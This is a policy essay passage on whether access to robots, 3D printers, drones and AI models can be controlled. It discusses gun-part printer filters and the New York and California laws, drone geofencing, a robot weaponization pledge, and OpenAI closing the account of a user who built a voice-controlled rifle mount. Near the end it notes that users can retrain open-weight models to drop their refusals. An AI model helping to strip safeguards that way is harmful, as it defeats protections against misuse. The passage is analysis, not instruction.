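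These few cases can't establish which approach is safer. Researchers also concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so a count of known flaws would make it look worse than rivals that nobody has examined. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the security of Unitree's G1 the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. They also found that it sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the owner. They couldn't confirm whether it sent sound or video too.

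In the Unitree cases, skilled outsiders found flaws despite the secrecy, which mainly limited what owners could do about them. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Secrecy also doesn't reliably prevent misuse. A talk listed by CCC, a German hackers' association, describes unlocking movements that Unitree had blocked on its consumer models. Such limits probably still stop most casual owners.

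### Who controls the robots?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a tension in releasing AI models, where openness spreads power but closedness makes harm easier to control. With robots, that power includes the ability to move machines in other people's homes. A company that can repair every robot overnight can also change what every robot does, and so can a government that pressures the company or an intruder who gets into its servers. The DJI vacuum case showed how easily an outsider can gain such access by accident.

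Open publishing mostly adds people who could each do a limited amount of harm, while central control increases the most harm one party could do by giving it control of many robots. Palma's fear is hypothetical for now, since no manufacturer is known to have turned its customers' robots against them. The rogue humanoids that he thinks people worry about too much are also hypothetical.

Publishing the code wouldn't remove this danger by itself, because a robot with open software can still depend on a central server. Open projects can also become single points of failure. Righetti and Boulanin mention an attempt by unknown people to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, a free program distributed with the Linux operating system. The most direct protection is to let owners disconnect a robot and still use it, which a manufacturer could do without publishing anything.

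### What would settle the argument?

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a matter of degree, citing Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face and distinguishes six levels between fully closed and fully open. A developer can release work in stages, publish a weaker version or give the full version only to trusted researchers. Palma accepts that export controls, policies on dual-use research and weapons treaties apply to robotics, and objects only to secrecy as the default. Export rules can cover files as well as parts, as they did with the Liberator pistol, so he too accepts that some material should be withheld.

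They still differ over how much to hold back, and it is unclear how well any of the methods would work. Solaiman warns that restricting downloads is unreliable, because people with access can pass the files on. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the first stage. Solaiman still thinks such restrictions create some obstacles. Licences are a weaker safeguard, since someone planning an assault won't worry about breaching one. LeRobot's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

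*General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), a pledge by the open-source group Open Robotics and companies including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, is a precedent for red lines. It commits the signatories, but not the people who download their code or buy their robots.

Better evidence would narrow the disagreement. Righetti and Boulanin want the robotics community to keep a systematic record of real misuse, including which technology people used. If most cases involved finished commercial products, Palma would have the stronger argument. Researchers could test this more directly by giving beginners a robot and an AI agent, letting only half of them use public robotics code and models, and comparing what the two groups manage to do. If both groups did equally well, withholding the material would achieve little. Nobody seems to have run such a trial.

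On present evidence, the case for restricting access is strongest for mature, ready-to-run systems that give cheap machines an ability attackers want and hobbyists seldom need, such as flying a drone despite radio jamming. The case is weak for teaching material and ordinary walking software, because many people use them harmlessly and an attacker can get them by buying a finished robot.

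## Where can access be controlled, and do the controls work?

Withholding a design is one way to keep a machine from people who would misuse it. Manufacturers can also limit what their products do, governments can require owners to identify themselves, and AI companies can close accounts. These controls work best when people can't get what they need elsewhere. That is rarely the case with hobby technology, because someone turned away by one seller can often build, borrow or download it.

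The most ambitious attempt to create a point of control concerns 3D printers. In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to ensure that shops sell only printers that block the printing of gun parts. About a third of American states already ban or regulate homemade guns, according to ABC News, but those laws apply to the people who make the guns, not the equipment they use.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

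A print job starts as a 3D model, a file that describes the shape of an object. A program called a slicer cuts the model into thin horizontal layers and converts them into instructions for the printer, such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shows a simple rectangular part that takes 173,490 lines of instructions. The printer follows them one by one, without a model of the finished object.

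A blocking system would add a check before printing starts:

1. Software takes the 3D model, or tries to rebuild the shape from the printer's instructions.
2. It measures the shape's dimensions and other structural features.
3. It compares these with a library of known gun parts. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the text of the statute, lets the state build such a library and add scans of guns that police have seized.
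4. If the match is close enough, the printer refuses the job.

Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, says the technology is "ready to be applied to this problem".

The check could run in either of two places, and both have drawbacks. If it runs in the slicer, the printer has to reject instructions from every other slicer, because owners could otherwise use one without the check. EFF expects many manufacturers to choose this design. Their customers would then depend on the manufacturer's software, and might lose the use of the printer if the company closed.

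A check that runs in the printer has only the long list of printing instructions to work from. EFF says the computers inside many printers are too weak to work out the object's shape from these instructions, so the printer would have to send each job to a server. Small companies would then have to upload designs for unreleased products, and patients would have to upload designs for medical devices.

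### Misses and false alarms

A filter's operators have to decide how closely a print job must match a gun part before the filter blocks it. Suppose the world's roughly 3 million printers each run 100 jobs a year, and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000. It would then block about 300,000 harmless jobs a year. Requiring a closer match would reduce that number, but the filter would miss more altered gun parts.

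Better software would reduce this trade-off but not remove it, because an object's shape doesn't reveal its purpose. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article in the 3D-printing trade press, asks how a filter could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a real weapon from a replica. Film props and toy guns are especially hard to classify because they are meant to look like guns.

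Altered designs are the bigger problem for the police. EFF says it takes very little skill to change a design enough to get it past a filter. Even if it took a lot, only one skilled person would have to do it, because everyone else could download the result. The library's managers could add each new version only after it appeared, and designers would then change it again. The online groups that design printed guns have plenty of people willing to try.

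In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sympathises with the goal of print blocking but doesn't think it will work. He compares it to DRM, the software meant to stop people copying films and music, because both try to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing.

There is hardly any evidence yet that software can reliably stop printers from making gun parts. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill as it stood in June, reports that staff could find no existing performance standard for this kind of software. They expected it both to block some harmless jobs and to let some gun parts through. Several bills cite a product from a small Spanish company as the solution, but All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* could find no information about it except a 2024 press release. Searching for similar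 shapes is an established technique, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether it works reliably on millions of cheap printers when people are trying to fool it.

### Who wants the filter

Everytown sponsored California's bill, and the California Police Chiefs Association backed it. Everytown told legislators that filtering technology already exists and could stop a gun from being made, while earlier laws mostly punish people after they have made one. Its report *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists recent police finds, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. In another case, investigators accused a 16-year-old student in San Diego of supplying firearms.

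The best argument for a filter is probably that it might stop teenagers, such as a 16-year-old who downloads a popular design and sends it to a new printer. Someone who already runs a workshop and sells guns has more reason to find a way round it.

The printing industry is divided over the legislation in both states. Bill Decker's Association of 3D Printing supports it, but Decker told reporters that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. According to *Why California’s 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, the signatories of a letter against the bill include the printer manufacturer Prusa Research, the VORON Design project and Adrian Bowyer, who founded RepRap. VORON and RepRap publish designs for printers that people build at home. That points to a gap in both states' legislation, since someone who builds a printer from ordinary parts never has to buy one with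 a filter.

Gun-rights groups otherwise have little in common with EFF, but they make some of the same technical arguments. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, says that, according to 3D-printing professionals, the technology doesn't exist and can't be built. The California Rifle & Pistol Association argues that criminals will ignore the rules or buy printers in another state, and that the law raises serious constitutional problems.

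The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026) finds little conflict between the bill and the constitutional right to bear arms, because the bill regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. It finds the free speech question less clear. American courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech, and requiring manufacturers to install particular software might be compelled speech.

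EFF is probably right that a filter won't stop a determined person, but one could still be worth having if it stopped enough other people. The decline of gun kits suggests that even moderate extra work puts many people off. But losing the kits affected almost nobody except people who wanted a homemade gun, while a filter would check every toy, bracket and spare part that anyone prints, so it would have to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile.

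### When the printer laws take effect

Neither state blocks anything yet. New York's governor signed its law on 27 May 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The state then had 90 days to convene experts, who have a year to recommend standards. Officials get another nine months to write the rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban begins in about May 2029. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until they change their minds.

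California's timetable is looser because its sales ban depends on when ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard for blocking technology. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) gives the final text, which became law on 26 September as chapter 461 of that year's statutes. From July 2027, the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard that shows the technology is feasible. Once it has, the department has two years to write its own requirements, and the ban follows a year later. Committee staff heard in June that ASTM would not publish until a few months before September 2028.

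| Step | New York | California, if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Law signed | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Experts' advice or industry standard | About August 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| State's requirements, at the latest | About May 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Sales ban, at the latest | About May 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| If blocking proves infeasible | No rules until the experts find otherwise | The department can stop checking after 1 July 2029 |

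The June version of California's bill was much tougher, with fixed deadlines, a sales ban from December 2029, penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation, and a new crime of disabling the filter to make guns. Legislators removed all of these in August. Fabbaloo's Kerry Stevenson speculates that they knew the idea wouldn't work but didn't want to vote against a gun-control bill, so they left it to ASTM to end it. Whatever their motives, the final text lets the whole scheme lapse without anyone in California having to vote against it. EFF complains that the amended bill relies on manufacturers and resellers to police themselves.

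Both laws apply to sales, so printers that people already own will keep working, but owners may have trouble selling them. The final version lacks the June version's exemption for private sales of older printers, although the department can add exemptions.

New York also has a control that starts much sooner. Since late August 2026, it has been a misdemeanour to knowingly give a file for printing a gun to someone without the right licences, unless the giver reasonably believes that the recipient won't misuse it. The law doesn't apply when neither person is in the state (New York State Legislature, 2026). Prosecutors can therefore charge a local distributor, but most of the websites and their users will be outside the state.

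A similar filter for robots would be even harder to build. A filter for gun parts can check for their shape, but a robot makes the same movements whether it is following a friend or a stalking victim.

### Identifying the owner

Drone rules are mostly meant to make owners identifiable. American hobbyists have to register any drone that weighs 250 grams or more and mark it with a registration number. Since September 2023, such drones have also had to broadcast their identity and position by radio, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The FAA calls this Remote ID, and it works like a number plate that police can read from the ground. The FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because many owners couldn't get the equipment in time.

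More than a million registrations suggest that many owners cooperate, but these are presumably the more careful ones, and someone planning an attack has no reason to register. Even a compliant drone's signal is useful only if someone is monitoring it. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation.

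The weight limit leaves another gap. The DJI Mini 3 Pro that Peter Akemann flew into a firefighting plane weighs just under 250 grams with its standard battery, so a hobbyist can fly one without registering it or broadcasting anything. Where police look hard for violations, as they did at the World Cup, they find many.

Geofencing depends less on the owner's cooperation. The drone's software compares its satellite position with a map and stops it from taking off in or entering a forbidden area. DJI built this into its drones for about a decade, and owners with permission to fly in certain restricted areas could unlock those areas. In January 2025 the company replaced the restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, a year after making a similar change in much of Europe. DJI said that regulators now had tools such as Remote ID and that responsibility belonged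 with the pilot. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed a lot to safety, particularly among pilots who didn't know the rules.

Schulman's argument is good, because most drone trouble in peaceful countries comes from those pilots, but the crude figures don't show that he was right about the consequences. The FAA received fewer reports of drones near airports in the last quarter of 2025, after the restrictions had gone, than in the same quarter of 2019, when they were in force. These reports are too unreliable to prove that geofencing made no difference, but a large surge would probably have shown up. Geofencing also didn't prevent Akemann's collision, which happened four days before DJI announced the change.

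The same New York act that covers printers also makes it a misdemeanour to fly a drone without permission within 500 feet of places such as airports, prisons, schools and gatherings of 500 people or more. Unlike registration, the act lets trained officers disable a drone in flight if it poses a credible threat, within the limits of federal law. They need reasonable suspicion to interfere with it electronically and probable cause, a higher standard, to use physical force. Hobby drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt if the pilot obeys federal rules and isn't reckless.

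These controls would not transfer easily to home robots. Registration helps when police find a machine and don't know whose it is, but most accidents with a home robot will happen in its owner's home, where it's clear whose robot it is. A map of forbidden areas wouldn't help much there either, though it might be useful for robots that people take outdoors. Manufacturers could address the danger more directly by limiting how fast the robots move near people.

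### What robot makers promised

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They said they did not object to the existing technology that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

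The record since then is mixed. The pledge may well have stopped some sales, but those leave no public trace, while the failures are easy to see. In April 2024 an American company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420, and the dog closely resembled a Unitree model. The next month, Chinese state television showed soldiers in a joint exercise with Cambodia using a robot dog that carried a rifle. That dog also appeared to be one of Unitree's, though the company has denied selling to the Chinese military.

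The pledge's main weakness is that both cases could have happened without Unitree breaking it. A manufacturer can question its first customer, but not the person who buys the robot from a reseller or second-hand. A company that breaks its promise also faces no penalty.

A manufacturer could do more by keeping the ability to disable its robots remotely and using it on any that customers arm. But central control carries the risks that the DJI vacuum case exposed, and those risks are too great to justify it just to stop a few people from mounting flamethrowers on robots.

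### Closing an AI account

AI companies are better placed to control access than robot makers because they deal with their users every day. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off an engineer known online as STS 3D, who had connected its model to a motorised rifle mount. His videos showed the mount turning and firing in response to spoken instructions. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models to develop weapons, and said it had identified the violation and told him to stop before journalists asked about it.

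The ban ended his access to the model, but he kept the rifle, the motors and what he had learned, and he could have switched to another company's model. He had also posted videos of himself breaking the rules. It is hard to know how many people do something similar without posting it, and a company that sees only a request to turn a motor by ten degrees may not be able to tell what is attached to the motor.

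OpenAI could do this because every request to its models passes through its own computers. With an open-weight model, there is no account to close. A licence can forbid use in weapons, but somebody would have to discover the breach and take the user to court. If the model refuses dangerous requests, users can retrain it to comply.

Models that run on home computers have probably caught up with the one in the videos, too. It dated from 2024, so if Epoch AI's lag of six to twelve months held, a hobbyist could have run something comparable by about the end of 2025. An account ban is therefore most useful for abilities that only the newest models have, and it keeps those abilities from a banned user for perhaps a year. After that, it mainly stops people who don't know about the alternatives or won't make the effort to use them. This still helps, because many people who misuse technology are impatient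 and poorly informed.

### Preparing instead of preventing

If access will spread anyway, governments might do better to prepare for it, as Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a dangerous ability is expensive, and only a few companies have one. The cost of matching it then falls quickly, so keeping the ability from spreading would take ever more intrusive control over computers and software. Toner would rather treat the ability's first appearance in a frontier model as a warning, and use the time before it becomes cheap (the adaptation buffer) to prepare society's defences.

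Jamie Bernardi and colleagues set out what those defences could be in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They trace a harm from the development of an AI system, through its spread and use, to the first damage and the wider consequences. Most AI policy deals with the early part of this chain, by changing what developers build or who can get it. Adaptation deals with the later part by making harmful use less likely, stopping that use from doing damage, or limiting the consequences of any damage.

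For a robot that strikes a spectator, the measures might be a law that makes reckless operators liable, a barrier in front of the stage, and insurance that pays for an injured child's dental treatment. For a hijacked fleet of robots, they might be prosecution of extortionists, a check that each customer can control only their own robot, and a battery switch that works without the internet. None of these requires anyone to know in advance which hobbyist is dangerous, and most would help with accidents as well as attacks. Bernardi and colleagues add that a society needs resilience, which they define as the capacity to keep spotting new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

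*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that policies to stop the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could hold powerful models, a failure or break-in at one of them would matter far more, and governments would need extraordinary powers to keep everyone else out. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer many overlapping protections, none of which has to be perfect. They point out that defenders can use AI too, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They also expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt even very capable technology.

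That last argument applies more strongly to companies than to individual attackers. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new robot, but someone who wants to hurt a neighbour does not. Still, the slow uptake of printed guns and armed drones among criminals in peaceful countries suggests that individuals also take time to change their habits.

### When the buffer is shorter than the law

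An adaptation buffer is useful only if society can adapt before it runs out. New York's printer law and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act each take about three years to go from signature to sales ban. By Epoch's figures, an ability that first appeared in a leading model on the day New York's governor signed the law would reach gaming computers between November 2026 and May 2027, at least two years before the printer ban begins.

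Legislators could shorten the process, but probably not to six months. Standards need testing, manufacturers need time to redesign products, and rushed rules would probably block even more harmless prints. Legislators could instead decide in advance what should happen when a model reaches a certain ability, which would avoid the wait for a new law but works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

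Printed guns show that a long buffer can go unused. The buffer was seven years, more than enough to pass a law that takes three, yet New York and California passed theirs thirteen years after the first design. For most of that period there were few printed guns to worry about, and it is difficult to get people to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened yet.

Ordinary legislation may be able to keep up with improvements in robot hands, motors and batteries, which are slow. Control software improves faster, so society will have to rely mostly on measures that are already in place or that companies can introduce quickly. For example, DJI fixed its vacuum cleaners without any new law, and a museum can put up a barrier in an afternoon.

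Preparation also works better against some harms than others. If a cheap robot injures a few people before anyone responds, the authorities can learn from those cases and tighten the rules. Nobody would accept the same approach to a pathogen that could kill millions on its first release. Toner's argument is therefore weakest for harms that arrive all at once. For these, it makes sense to keep existing chokepoints, such as DNA order screening, even if they only delay the harm.
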